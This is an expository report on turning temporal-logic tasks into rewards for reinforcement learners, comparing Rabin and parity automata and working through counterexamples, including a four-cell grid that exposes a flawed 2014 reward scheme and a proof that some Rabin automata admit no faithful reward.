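# How the choice of automaton changes what reinforcement learners optimize

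## Properties of infinite runs, the automata that express them, and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, tries out actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximize the total reward. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward. This is easy for a maze, where the learner can be rewarded for reaching the exit. It is harder for a task such as "visit both rooms again and again, forever, and never enter the danger zone", because there is no moment of completion to reward. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe writing reward functions by hand as often tedious and error-prone. Their paper belongs to a line of research that derives the rewards from a logical description of the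 task.

Designers usually turn a task into rewards by using an automaton, a small machine that reads observations from the environment one at a time and changes state accordingly. The designer writes the task as a formula, software converts the formula into an automaton, and the automaton's state changes determine the rewards. Shao (2025) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that the designer must still decide when, where and how much to reward the learner. That decision depends on the automaton, and infinitely many automata express any given task. They all classify the same behaviours as successful, but they can differ in their states, their transitions and how they mark success, so the same reward rule can produce different rewards and eventually different behaviour.

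### Environments, policies and reward totals

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Each state also has a label listing the basic facts that are true in it.

Most of this section can be illustrated with a two-room example. A robot starts in room A, which is labeled a. Room B is labeled b. In either room the robot can choose *stay* or *switch*. Switching always works. Staying always works in A, but B has a sloping floor, so each attempt to stay there has a one-in-ten chance of sending the robot back to A.

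A run is the infinite sequence of states and actions produced as the agent acts. A policy (often called a "strategy" in the literature) is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on everything that has happened so far. A policy is positional if it always picks the same action in the same state, without using history or randomness. The two rooms allow only four positional policies. "Stay in A one step longer than last time, then switch" is also a policy, but it is not positional.

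To compare policies one needs a single number for an infinite stream of rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$, and two such numbers are common. The discounted reward weights later payments less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

The average reward is the value that $\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}[r_1 + \cdots + r_N]$ approaches as $N$ grows. A reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and an average of 1. If the reward comes only at every second step, starting with step two, the discounted total falls to $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ and the average to one half. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted totals are 10 and about 4.7. Kazemi and colleagues prefer the average for tasks that never end, because discounting gives more weight to earlier rewards. A discount factor very close to 1 reduces that bias, but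 it makes most algorithms that learn discounted values unstable.

Q-learning, the algorithm behind many of the experiments in this field, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,u)$ of the discounted reward available after taking action $u$ in state $s$, and after each step it nudges one entry toward the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,u) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u')\right)$$

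Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The method is model-free, meaning it never estimates the environment's transition probabilities. The table converges to the true values if the rewards are bounded, $\gamma$ is below 1, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

For both discounted and average reward, every finite MDP has a positional policy that achieves the maximum. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) conclude in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that if the best way to carry out a task requires memory beyond the current state, no assignment of rewards to those states can express the task correctly. The state must therefore first be extended to include whatever the robot needs to know about the past.

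### Infinite words and temporal logic

The labels along a run form an infinite word. The robot that switches rooms at every step, for example, produces ababab…. A property is a set of infinite words, and a run has the property if its word belongs to the set. A property is omega-regular if some finite automaton on infinite words accepts it ("omega" denotes the length of the sequence 1, 2, 3, …).

People rarely write automata by hand. They write formulas, most often in linear temporal logic (LTL). In LTL the formula a holds of a word if the first letter is a. X φ means that φ holds from the next position on. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some position and φ holds at every position before it. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice: F φ for "eventually φ" and G φ for "always φ". Stacked, they speak about the long run. GF a says that at every position another a still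 lies ahead, so the word contains infinitely many a's, while FG a says that from some position on there is nothing but a. The task from the opening paragraph becomes

GF room1 ∧ GF room2 ∧ G ¬danger.

Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular property, but some omega-regular properties cannot be defined in LTL. The standard example is "a holds at every even position, and anything may hold at the odd positions".

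The property FG a ∨ FG b, which recurs below, holds when a word eventually settles on one letter. The word bbabaaaa… has it, and ababab… does not. No finite beginning determines whether a word has the property, because after any number of letters the word can still settle or keep changing forever. A learner that watches the rooms sees only a finite beginning of a run, so it never observes whether the run succeeds or fails.

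### Acceptance conditions

An automaton has finitely many states, one of which is the starting state, and transitions between them, each of which reads one letter. It is deterministic if every state has exactly one transition for every letter, so that each word has exactly one run through the machine. (Nondeterministic automata offer choices along the way, and those bring difficulties of their own.)

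An automaton accepts a finite word if it stops in an accepting state. A run on an infinite word has no last state, so acceptance depends instead on which transitions recur, that is, occur infinitely often. Five such conditions matter here, and a machine with a single state and one loop per letter can illustrate them all.

- A Büchi condition names a set of accepting transitions and asks that at least one of them recur. If the loop for a is accepting and the loop for b is not, the machine accepts the words with infinitely many a's, GF a.
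- A generalized Büchi condition names several sets and asks that each of them contain a recurring transition. With the a-loop in one set and the b-loop in another, the machine accepts the words in which both letters keep coming back, GF a ∧ GF b.
- A Rabin condition consists of pairs, each with a bad set and a good set. The run succeeds if for at least one pair no bad transition recurs and some good transition does. A single pair with the b-loop as bad and the a-loop as good gives FG a.
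- A Streett condition also consists of pairs but makes a demand on every one: if a bad transition recurs, then a good transition from the same pair must recur too. Take the letters "request", "grant" and "idle", with the request loop as bad and the grant loop as good. The machine accepts every word except those in which requests go on forever and grants dry up.
- A parity condition gives each transition a number, its priority, and accepts if the highest recurring priority is odd. Priority 1 on the a-loop and 2 on the b-loop gives FG a again, since a recurring b makes the maximum even.

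The parity convention varies between papers. In this report, the highest recurring priority must be odd. Casares (2025), in *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*, instead requires the lowest recurring priority to be even.

Deterministic automata with Rabin, Streett or parity conditions can express every omega-regular property, but deterministic Büchi automata cannot. The settling property is a counterexample. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the words that settle. The word aaaa… settles, so the automaton must take an accepting transition after finitely many a's. If the input switches to b at that point and stays there, the word still settles, so the automaton must take another accepting transition after finitely many b's. Switching back to a then forces another, and so on. Switching forever in this way produces a word that changes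 letter infinitely often, and so does not settle, but the automaton accepts it because it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

Older textbooks, and many tools, put the marks on states instead of transitions. Converting state marks to transition marks requires no new states, because each transition can take the mark of the state it leaves, as Casares does. Converting in the other direction can require more states. For example, "infinitely many a's" takes one state with marks on transitions but two with marks on states, because the extra state has to record that an a was just read. For a Büchi automaton with marks on transitions, deciding whether a state-marked copy of a given size exists (one that duplicates the original's states but keeps its runs) is already NP-complete. The extra states don't affect which words are accepted, but they matter when rewards depend on the automaton's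 transitions, because every additional state changes what the learner sees.

### One property, two automata

The smallest deterministic Rabin automaton for the settling property has one state with two loops and two pairs. In one pair the b-loop is bad and the a-loop is good, and the other pair reverses these roles. So the automaton accepts if exactly one of a and b occurs infinitely often.

A parity automaton for this property needs more than one state. With a single state, the a-loop would need an odd priority because the automaton must accept aaaa…, and the b-loop would need one because it must accept bbbb…. The highest recurring priority of ababab… would then also be odd, so the automaton would accept a word that never settles on one letter. Two states are enough. They record the last letter, with "last letter a" as the starting state, and a transition has priority 1 if it repeats the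 last letter and priority 2 if it changes it. Hahn and colleagues, who use this property as their first example in the 2022 paper, give the same two sizes. With marks on states, their Rabin automaton has two states and their parity automaton has three. The difference is small here, but in general a translation from Rabin to parity can multiply the number of states by a factorial.

Three words show the two automata at work.

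| Word | Loops that recur (Rabin) | Priorities (parity) | Result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| abbbb… | b only | 1, 2, then 1 forever | accept |
| ababab… | a and b | 1, then 2 forever | reject |
| ab aabb aaabbb … | a and b | mostly 1, with a 2 at every change of letter | reject |

The Rabin and parity automata agree on every infinite word. A word settles exactly when its letter changes only finitely often. If it settles, the run eventually stops taking one of the Rabin automaton's loops, and the parity automaton eventually stops producing priority 2. Otherwise, both loops and priority 2 occur infinitely often.

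The blocks in the table's last word keep growing, so the changes become rarer. After a hundred rounds the word has 10,100 letters and only 199 changes, less than 2%, and the proportion keeps falling toward zero. This doesn't affect acceptance, because a transition can occur infinitely often even as its rate falls to zero.

### The product MDP

The product MDP connects an automaton to an environment by running them side by side. Each of its states is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state, in that order. When the robot acts, the environment moves according to its transition probabilities, and the automaton reads the label of the room the robot was in. The product doesn't require a model of the environment, because a program can track the automaton's state as the robot moves.

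The product of the two rooms with the Rabin automaton has two states, because the automaton adds nothing to the room. The product with the parity automaton has four states, each written as a pair whose second entry is the last letter read.

| Product state | Letter read next | Priority | *stay* leads to | *switch* leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, a) | a | 1 | (A, a) | (B, a) |
| (B, a) | b | 2 | (B, b) with probability 0.9, (A, b) with 0.1 | (A, b) |
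| (B, b) | b | 1 | (B, b) with probability 0.9, (A, b) with 0.1 | (A, b) |
| (A, b) | a | 2 | (A, a) | (B, a) |

In the first row, the robot leaves A for B at priority 1. Priority 2 comes one step later, when the automaton reads the b, and by then the robot has no action that avoids it. Such delays are normal in products and are one reason why learning on them takes time.

A positional policy on the product can use both entries, so when the robot follows it in the rooms, the automaton's state serves as a small memory. The parity product lets the robot act differently in B depending on whether it has just arrived, but the Rabin product does not. Two automata for the same property can therefore give the learner different sets of positional policies to choose from.

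The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy has the property. For the settling property and a robot that starts in A, "always stay" has satisfaction probability 1. A robot that tries to stay in B and leaves A as soon as it lands there has satisfaction probability 0 because, although it spends ten elevenths of its time in B, it slips back to A infinitely often. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between staying in A forever and switching forever has satisfaction probability one half. The optimal satisfaction probability is the highest that any policy can achieve, which here is 1.

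### Where runs end up

End components make it possible to compute these probabilities without listing infinite runs, which would be infeasible. An end component is a set of states, with selected actions for each state, where the selected actions can never lead outside the set and can lead from any state in it to any other. Room A with *stay* is an end component, and so are the two rooms with all their actions. Room B with *stay* is not, because the slope means that *stay* can lead out of the room.

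Under any policy, a run ends up in an end component with probability 1 and remains there. Some state-action pairs recur infinitely often in the run, and because there are only finitely many pairs, the run eventually uses no others. If a recurring pair leads to a state $t$ with probability $p > 0$, the probability of missing $t$ on $n$ consecutive uses of the pair is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. (On the slope, the probability of fifty successful attempts in a row to stay in B is about half a percent.) So $t$ also recurs with probability 1, which means that the recurring pairs never lead outside the recurring states. These states are also connected, since the run keeps travelling from each of them to all the others. These are the two requirements in the definition of an end component, and the argument makes no assumption about how the policy picks its actions.

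The same reasoning applies to the product, where acceptance depends only on what recurs forever. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) calls an end component of the product accepting if every run that eventually stays inside it is accepting. The optimal satisfaction probability is then the highest probability with which a policy can make the run enter an accepting end component and stay there. In the Rabin product of the two rooms, the end component consisting of room A and the action *stay* is accepting. The end component with both rooms and all actions is not, because a run that switches rooms forever stays inside it without being accepting.

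Kazemi and colleagues, who work with Büchi conditions alone, require only that the component contain an accepting transition. This is enough for a Büchi condition because a policy can take every available action in an end component infinitely often, and so takes the accepting transition infinitely often. It would not be enough for a Rabin condition, because the same policy would also take any bad transitions in the component infinitely often.

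If the environment is known, graph algorithms find the accepting end components and linear programming maximizes the probability of reaching one. A model-free learner has no graph to search, so it needs rewards.

### What a learner maximizes

Two automata are equivalent if they accept exactly the same infinite words. The Rabin and parity automata for the settling property are equivalent, so every policy in the two rooms has the same satisfaction probability under both, and anyone computing that probability from a known model can use the more convenient one. However, a learner maximizes the total of the rewards assigned to transitions, and equivalence does not constrain that total.

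Suppose a naive reward rule gives 1 for every transition that the acceptance condition counts in the run's favour and 0 for the rest. In the Rabin automaton, each loop is good for one of the pairs, so the robot receives 1 at every step whatever it does. Always staying and always switching therefore receive the same reward, although one satisfies the property with certainty and the other never does. In the parity automaton, the rule rewards only transitions with priority 1, so staying in A still yields 1 per step, while switching forever soon yields 0.

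So the parity version leads the learner to the right behavior in these two rooms, at least if the learner maximizes average reward and considers only positional policies on the product. The restriction to positional policies is necessary because a robot that stays in A for longer and longer stretches, with a short visit to B in between, also earns an average reward of 1 but satisfies the property with probability 0.

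The parity version also fails in other environments, even among positional policies. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. Behind the first, a fair coin flip determines whether it sees the letter a forever or a and b in strict alternation, so the satisfaction probability and the average reward are both one half. Behind the second, the letter changes at every tenth step forever, which gives a satisfaction probability of 0 but an average reward of 0.9. A learner that maximizes average reward takes the second door. In their 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues write that for such objectives "the frequency of reward collected is not what matters".

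Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, call a translation from objective to rewards faithful if every policy that maximizes reward also maximizes the probability of achieving the objective. For some acceptance conditions, no scheme that assigns rewards directly to the automaton's transitions is faithful. For others, faithful schemes exist but typically have a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment, which the learner does not know. Shao gives this as one reason why methods with optimality guarantees have been impractical.

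Faithfulness concerns only the policies that maximize the reward, and a learner may fail to find them. Hahn and colleagues therefore treat effectiveness as a separate requirement: the learner should reach optimal policies reliably and quickly. One of their test problems, a four-state environment called riskReward, illustrates the difference. One policy there takes an accepting transition at every step, but only with probability 0.9, while another takes one at every second step with certainty. A reward of 1 per accepting transition favours the risky policy, so the scheme is unfaithful. Yet in the training run they report for this scheme, Q-learning returned the safe policy, which satisfies the property with probability 1. They attribute this to the learner not having converged to a reward-maximizing policy.

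## Rewarding Rabin pairs on a four-cell grid

The naive rule in the two-room example rewarded good transitions and ignored bad ones. An obvious improvement is to penalize the bad ones. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, by Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), builds a learning method on this idea. Hahn and colleagues credit them with the first attempt to learn omega-regular tasks from rewards without a known model. The paper gives a proof that the method finds a policy with satisfaction probability 1 whenever one exists, but the proof contains an error that can be shown on a four-cell grid.

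### One reward function per pair

The method converts an LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton (DRA) and forms the product with the environment. Each Rabin pair $i$ then gets its own reward function:

$$\rho_i(\text{transition}) = \begin{cases} R_+ & \text{if the transition is in the good set of pair } i \\ -R_- & \text{if it is in the bad set of pair } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

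(The 2014 paper puts the rewards on states. The version with transitions comes from Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper and fits the automata used here.)

A run succeeds if it satisfies any one pair, but nobody knows beforehand which pair the learner can satisfy in the environment. Sadigh and colleagues therefore train one policy for each pair, then check each policy by looking at where its runs can end up. Their learner estimates transition probabilities by counting, and it pools the counts across automaton states. In the two rooms, for example, the floor of B slopes the same way in every automaton state, so one attempt to stay in B would update the estimates for every product state that contains B.

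The theorem applies when some policy has satisfaction probability 1. In that case, there are a Rabin pair, a threshold for the discount factor and a threshold for the penalty ratio $R_-/R_+$ such that, beyond both thresholds, every policy that maximizes the discounted reward for that pair also has satisfaction probability 1. Intuitively, a discount factor near 1 makes the reward from an endless stream of good transitions outweigh any one-off loss, while a high penalty outweighs any reward a policy could collect while taking bad transitions forever.

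The two thresholds can conflict even with a single pair. Suppose a robot can either wait forever in a neutral state for a reward of 0, or take one bad transition and then good transitions forever. With $R_+ = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, taking the bad transition immediately is worth $-R_- + 0.99/0.01 = 99 - R_-$. If the penalty exceeds 99, waiting is optimal, although it can't satisfy the pair. A high enough discount factor makes the bad transition worth taking again, but a larger penalty can then make waiting optimal. The designer therefore has to set the penalty before choosing the discount factor. In the appendix of the 2014 paper, one half of the proof chooses a discount factor for a fixed penalty, and the other half chooses a penalty for a fixed discount factor.

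Maximizing average reward avoids this problem because one-off losses of reward don't affect the long-run average. Hahn and colleagues restate the theorem to say that, for some pair and every sufficiently high penalty ratio, maximizing the average reward gives satisfaction probability 1. The grid is a counterexample to this version.

The experiments in the 2014 paper could not have revealed the error, because both used automata with only one Rabin pair, so the learner never had to choose between pairs. In the first, a robot on a five-by-five grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. The rewards were +500 and −500, the discount factor was 0.98, and training took 600 trials of 200 steps. In the second, the learner controlled the traffic lights at two intersections, with a 37-state automaton and 11,840 product states.

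### Four cells and two ways to succeed

Hahn and colleagues arrange four cells in a square. The robot begins in a start cell with no label. The other cell in its row has the label g₀, the other cell in its column has the label g₁, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label b, for bad. In every cell the robot can *rest*, which leaves it where it is, or *go*, which moves it to the other cell in the same row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in the same column with probability $1-p$, where $0 < p < 1$. The task is

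[(FG g₀) ∨ (FG g₁)] ∧ G ¬b,

or "settle in one of the good cells and never enter the bad one". This is easy. *Go* can't take the robot from the start cell to the bad cell, because the two touch only at a corner. So the robot can go once, land in one of the good cells, and rest there forever. This policy has satisfaction probability 1.

The Rabin automaton starts in a state called *safe* and moves to a state called *trap* when it reads b, after which it never leaves. While it stays in *safe*, every letter with g₀ is good for the g₀ pair and every letter without g₀ is bad. The g₁ pair works the same way with g₁. The transitions into and inside *trap* belong to no set. The reward therefore depends only on the robot's current cell until the robot visits the bad cell, and it stays at 0 from then on.

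| Where the robot is | Reward for the g₀ pair | Reward for the g₁ pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start cell | $-R_-$ | $-R_-$ | $-2R_-$ |
| g₀ cell | $R_+$ | $-R_-$ | $R_+ - R_-$ |
| g₁ cell | $-R_-$ | $R_+$ | $R_+ - R_-$ |
| Bad cell, and anywhere afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a learner trains on the g₀ pair and *go* takes it to the g₁ cell, it has already done everything the task requires, but it receives $R_-$ at every step it stays there. To earn $R_+$, it must leave and reach the g₀ cell. The two good cells are not neighbours, so *go* takes it either back to the start cell, from which it can try again, or into the bad cell.

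The average reward of a positional policy depends only on where its runs end up. Resting in the g₀ cell yields $R_+$ per step, the trap yields 0, and resting in either of the other two cells yields $-R_-$. The best policy therefore never rests outside the g₀ cell, and its average reward is $R_+$ times the probability that it gets there before it hits the bad cell. Call this probability $v$ from the start cell and $w$ from the g₁ cell. From the start cell the robot reaches the g₀ cell with probability $p$ and the g₁ cell otherwise. From the g₁ cell it enters the bad cell with probability $p$ and returns to the start cell otherwise:

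$$v = p + (1-p)\,w, \qquad w = (1-p)\,v.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $v = p + (1-p)^2 v$, and therefore

$$v = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{p(2-p)} = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

For the g₁ pair the probabilities swap roles. The robot reaches its target from the start cell with probability $1-p$. From the g₀ cell it returns to the start cell with probability $p$ and enters the bad cell otherwise. Writing $v'$ for the probability of success from the start cell,

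$$v' = (1-p) + p^2 v', \qquad\text{so}\qquad v' = \frac{1-p}{1-p^2} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

Hahn and colleagues report these two values. At $p = 1/2$ both equal two thirds, so whichever pair the learner trains on, the reward-maximizing policy enters the bad cell in one run out of three. At $p = 0.9$ the g₀ pair gives about 0.91 and the g₁ pair about 0.53. The better of the two is always at least two thirds but never reaches 1, so neither policy would pass the final check for satisfaction probability 1. A user who trusted the theorem would then conclude that the task can't be completed with certainty.

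### Why stronger parameters make it worse

Take $p = 1/2$, $R_+ = 1$ and the g₀ pair. Chasing the g₀ cell earns an average of 2/3 whatever the penalty, because the robot incurs only finitely many penalties on the way. Going once and then resting earns $1/2 - R_-/2$, since half of all runs rest in the g₁ cell. This is −4.5 at a penalty of 10 and −49.5 at a penalty of 100. A robot that always chooses *go* eventually enters the bad cell with probability 1 and earns an average of 0. So for any penalty above 1, this policy, which always fails, earns more than going once and then resting, which always succeeds. Even with no penalty, the correct policy earns only 1/2, less than the 2/3 from chasing the g₀ cell.

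Changing the discount factor does not help. A robot that rests in the g₁ cell forever accumulates a total penalty of $R_-/(1-\gamma)$, which for a penalty of 10 per step is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Even if *go* led straight to the bad cell every time, leaving would add only one more penalty of 10. Leaving is therefore optimal at every discount factor between 0 and 1, and its advantage grows as the factor approaches 1.

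Adding a penalty to the trap doesn't stop the learner from leaving the g₁ cell. A designer could add the trap's transitions to both bad sets without changing the accepted words, because runs in the trap fail anyway. Resting in the g₁ cell and sitting in the trap would then both incur the penalty $R_-$ at every step. But a robot that chooses *go* in the g₁ cell still has a chance of reaching the g₀ cell (one third at $p = 1/2$), so leaving can improve its long-run reward and can't reduce it.

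The mistake in the proof is a swap of two quantifiers. Sadigh and colleagues correctly define success with probability 1 to mean that almost every run satisfies some pair, and different runs may satisfy different pairs. Their appendix then replaces this with the condition that a single pair must be satisfied in every set of states where the policy's runs can end up. They omit the proof of this step, writing that it "readily follows". The policy of going once and then resting violates the condition, because some runs end in the g₀ cell and satisfy only the g₀ pair, while the others end in the g₁ cell and satisfy only the g₁ pair. The designer chooses the reward before chance determines which pair the robot should aim for.

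In their 2014 paper, Sadigh and colleagues also conjectured that, with appropriate weights, their method would maximize the satisfaction probability even where that probability cannot reach 1. The grid shows that this conjecture is false, because the method can miss the maximum when it is 1.

### Adding up the rewards of both pairs

If the trouble comes from choosing a pair too early, one could instead give the learner the sum of both pairs' rewards, as in the last column of the table. Staying in either good cell then yields $R_+ - R_-$ per step, so the learner no longer gains by moving from one to the other.

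Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty. If $R_-$ is smaller than $R_+$, resting in a good cell has a positive average reward, and the optimal policy is to go once and then rest. If $R_-$ is larger, as the theorem's high penalty ratio would normally require, resting in a good cell loses reward at every step, while the trap carries no penalty. The optimal policy is then to keep going until the robot hits the bad cell. This policy satisfies the specification with probability 0, which is worse than the result of training on either pair alone.

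This time, adding the trap's transitions to both bad sets helps. The trap then yields $-2R_-$ per step, which is less than $R_+ - R_-$, so going once and then resting is optimal for every positive reward and penalty. The extra marks don't change the automaton's states, its transitions or the words it accepts, but with summed rewards and a high penalty, they change the learner's outcome from certain failure to certain success.

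However, the repair relies on the shape of the grid. If the robot could step directly from one good cell to the other, it could alternate between them forever and still collect $R_+ - R_-$ at every step without settling in either. The one-state Rabin automaton for the two rooms has the same weakness. The next section covers Hahn and colleagues' later proof that, for some Rabin automata, no assignment of rewards to transitions is faithful.

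### The same task with one pair

The number of Rabin pairs depends on the automaton, and this task doesn't need two. A different automaton can track which label the run is currently relying on, using a state for g₀, a state for g₁ and a trap for b. In the g₀ state, a letter with g₀ keeps the automaton there and counts as good, while a letter without g₀ sends it to the g₁ state and counts as bad. The g₁ state works the same way with the labels swapped. If a word without b eventually has g₀ at every position, the automaton either settles in the g₀ state or stays in the g₁ state because g₁ also holds from then on. Either way, the bad transitions stop, and the same is true of words that eventually have g₁ at every position. In all other words without b, the bad transitions continue forever. This automaton therefore accepts the same words as the original, and it has a single Rabin pair.

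On the grid, a robot that goes once and then rests causes at most two bad transitions, then earns $R_+$ at every step, whichever good cell it landed in. No policy can have a higher average. A positional policy on this product can match that average only if its runs eventually take only good transitions, and such runs satisfy the task. The scheme from 2014 therefore gives the correct result on this grid if the designer switches to the other automaton and keeps the same environment, task and reward rule.

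This remedy doesn't work for every property because, as Hahn and colleagues note, for every $n$ there are omega-regular properties that no deterministic Rabin automaton with fewer than $n$ pairs can express. Even a single pair doesn't guarantee a faithful reward. The automaton in their second counterexample, the riskReward environment from the previous section, has one pair with an empty bad set. They replaced Rabin conditions with Büchi automata that have limited nondeterminism. With a four-state automaton of this type, their learner found a policy that satisfies the property with probability 1 on the four-cell grid.

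### Later variants and the Mungojerrie tool

Hiromoto and Ushio extended the scheme in a 2015 conference paper. Hahn and colleagues write that the extension, like the original, may miss optimal policies and underestimate the satisfaction probability, but give no separate example for it.

A later approach keeps the Rabin automaton but changes how the rewards add up. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) deals with environments in which an opponent also chooses actions, and it begins with automata that have one pair. Its rewards are never negative, and it varies the discount factor from state to state instead of penalizing bad states. A run succeeds if the set of states it ends up in contains a good state and no bad state, so the satisfaction probability is the probability of reaching such a set. This approach addresses a weakness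 of the 2014 scheme unrelated to the choice of pair, which is that the total reward depends on how often the robot takes good transitions.

Researchers working on Büchi-based rewards now treat the original scheme as a known error. Xuan and Wang (2024), for example, call it "not technically correct" in a remark in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, and study a Büchi-based reward instead.

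The scheme is still available in Mungojerrie, a program for testing reward schemes that combines learning algorithms with a model checker, so users can compute the true satisfaction probability of the policy a learner finds. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) lists the 2014 scheme as the only translation in the tool that may lead to suboptimal policies. The online documentation (University of Colorado Boulder, *Mungojerrie*) warns that the scheme "may produce incorrect results" and refers readers to both counterexamples. The four-cell grid is hard to reproduce there in its original form because the tool accepts Rabin automata with only one pair. A user would have to supply an equivalent one-pair automaton, and the failure would disappear with the three-state one described above.

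## A small Rabin automaton on which no reward function works

The four-cell grid is a counterexample to one way of rewarding Rabin pairs. In 2022, Hahn and colleagues proved that for some deterministic Rabin automata, no memoryless reward translation works. The rewards in such a translation depend only on the automaton's states and transitions and on numerical parameters. The theorem holds even if the designer tunes those parameters to the environment. One example is the single-state Rabin automaton for the settling property, FG a ∨ FG b.

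### One reward for each letter

This automaton has two transitions, the a-loop and the b-loop, so a memoryless reward consists of two numbers, $x$ for reading a and $y$ for reading b. If the rewards are random, $x$ and $y$ are their averages. Suppose the floor of room B is now level, so that *stay* and *switch* always work in both rooms.

Hahn and colleagues require the reward to rank policies by their probability of satisfying the property, up to an arbitrarily small error. Staying in A forever and staying in B forever both satisfy the property with probability 1, so both must earn the maximum reward, whichever room the robot starts in. This makes both actions optimal in both rooms. Under discounted or average reward, a robot that tosses a coin at every step to choose between *stay* and *switch* therefore earns the maximum too. But it stays put for the next $n$ steps with probability $2^{-n}$,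 so with probability 1 it keeps switching forever, and its satisfaction probability is 0.

Faithfulness is a weaker requirement than a correct ranking because it concerns only the policies that maximize the reward. With $x=1$ and $y=0$, the robot in the level rooms stays in A, which is a good solution. However, every choice of $x$ and $y$ fails in a single environment, where a fair coin sends the robot into one of two buildings. In the first building it chooses, once and for all, between reading a forever and alternating between a and b. In the second it chooses between reading b forever and alternating. A robot that never alternates has satisfaction probability 1.

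Alternating earns an average of $(x+y)/2$, which lies between $x$ and $y$. If $x$ is larger, alternating earns more than reading b forever, so the robot alternates in the second building. If $y$ is larger, it alternates in the first. If the two are equal, alternating ties with the correct choice in both buildings. So for any $x$ and $y$, even values tuned to the environment, some reward-maximizing policy fails in at least half of all runs.

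Discounting changes the weights but not the conclusion, even if the discount factor depends on the letter. Let $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ be the discount factors for the two letters, and let $V_a = x/(1-\lambda_a)$ and $V_b = y/(1-\lambda_b)$ be the values of reading a single letter forever. Alternating, starting with a, is worth

$$\frac{(1-\lambda_a)\,V_a + \lambda_a(1-\lambda_b)\,V_b}{1-\lambda_a\lambda_b}.$$

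The two weights are positive and add up to 1, so this value again lies between $V_a$ and $V_b$.

### What the parity automaton adds

The two-state parity automaton for the same property records the last letter in its state, so a reward function can give different rewards for repeating a letter and for changing it. If only repetitions are rewarded, the coin-tossing robot averages half as much reward as one that stays put.

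A plain penalty for switching is still not faithful in every MDP, as the earlier example with two doors shows. Suppose a repetition gives a reward of $x$ and a change gives $y$. The first door (repeating $a$ forever or strict alternation, with equal probability) then averages $(x+y)/2$, and the second (a change at every tenth step) averages $0.9x+0.1y$. A faithful reward must make the first average larger, which requires $y > x$, but then a robot in the level rooms would switch forever. A larger penalty does not help, because the comparison depends only on which of $x$ and $y$ is greater.

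A scheme that does work pays nothing along the way and instead stops the run at random. Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011), in *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games*, used this idea for two-player games without chance events. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, adapted it to learning. Suppose the priorities run from 0 to $k-1$, and pick a small number $\varepsilon$. After a transition with priority $i$, the run stops with probability

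$$\varepsilon^{\,k-i}.$$

It counts as a win if $i$ is odd and as a loss if $i$ is even. The learner receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of winning. For the settling property, $k$ is 3. Each change of letter causes a loss with probability $\varepsilon$, and each repetition causes a win with the much smaller probability $\varepsilon^2$.

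Behind the first door, the robot now wins about half the time, because reading $a$ forever eventually wins and strict alternation almost always loses. Behind the second, it has nine small chances of winning and one larger chance of losing. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it wins with probability 0.69, so the learner still takes the wrong door. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the probability is only 0.08, and the first door is better. The scheme also handles the robot that stays in A for ever longer stretches, because every short visit to B now risks a loss.

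The general proof has to control two errors. First, a run may stop before it reaches the end component where it would have remained. The probability of this is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps needed to get there, so it vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Second, inside the end component, a lower priority may stop the run before the highest one does. But each step up in priority multiplies the probability of stopping by $1/\varepsilon$, so the highest recurring priority stops almost every run as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Because there are only finitely many positional policies, there is a threshold for $\varepsilon$ below which every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the property.

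The 2020 proof doesn't say how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, derived explicit safe values. They number priorities so that 0 is the most important, and their bound on its stopping probability is

$$\alpha_0 \le \frac{\delta^n}{8\,(n!)^2 M^{2n^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of states, $\delta$ the smallest positive transition probability and $M$ the largest denominator among the probabilities. With four states, $\delta = 0.1$ and $M = 10$, this is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$, and less important priorities need far smaller values still. No training run could wait for an event that rare, and Berthon and colleagues themselves consider the reduction unlikely to be efficient in practice.

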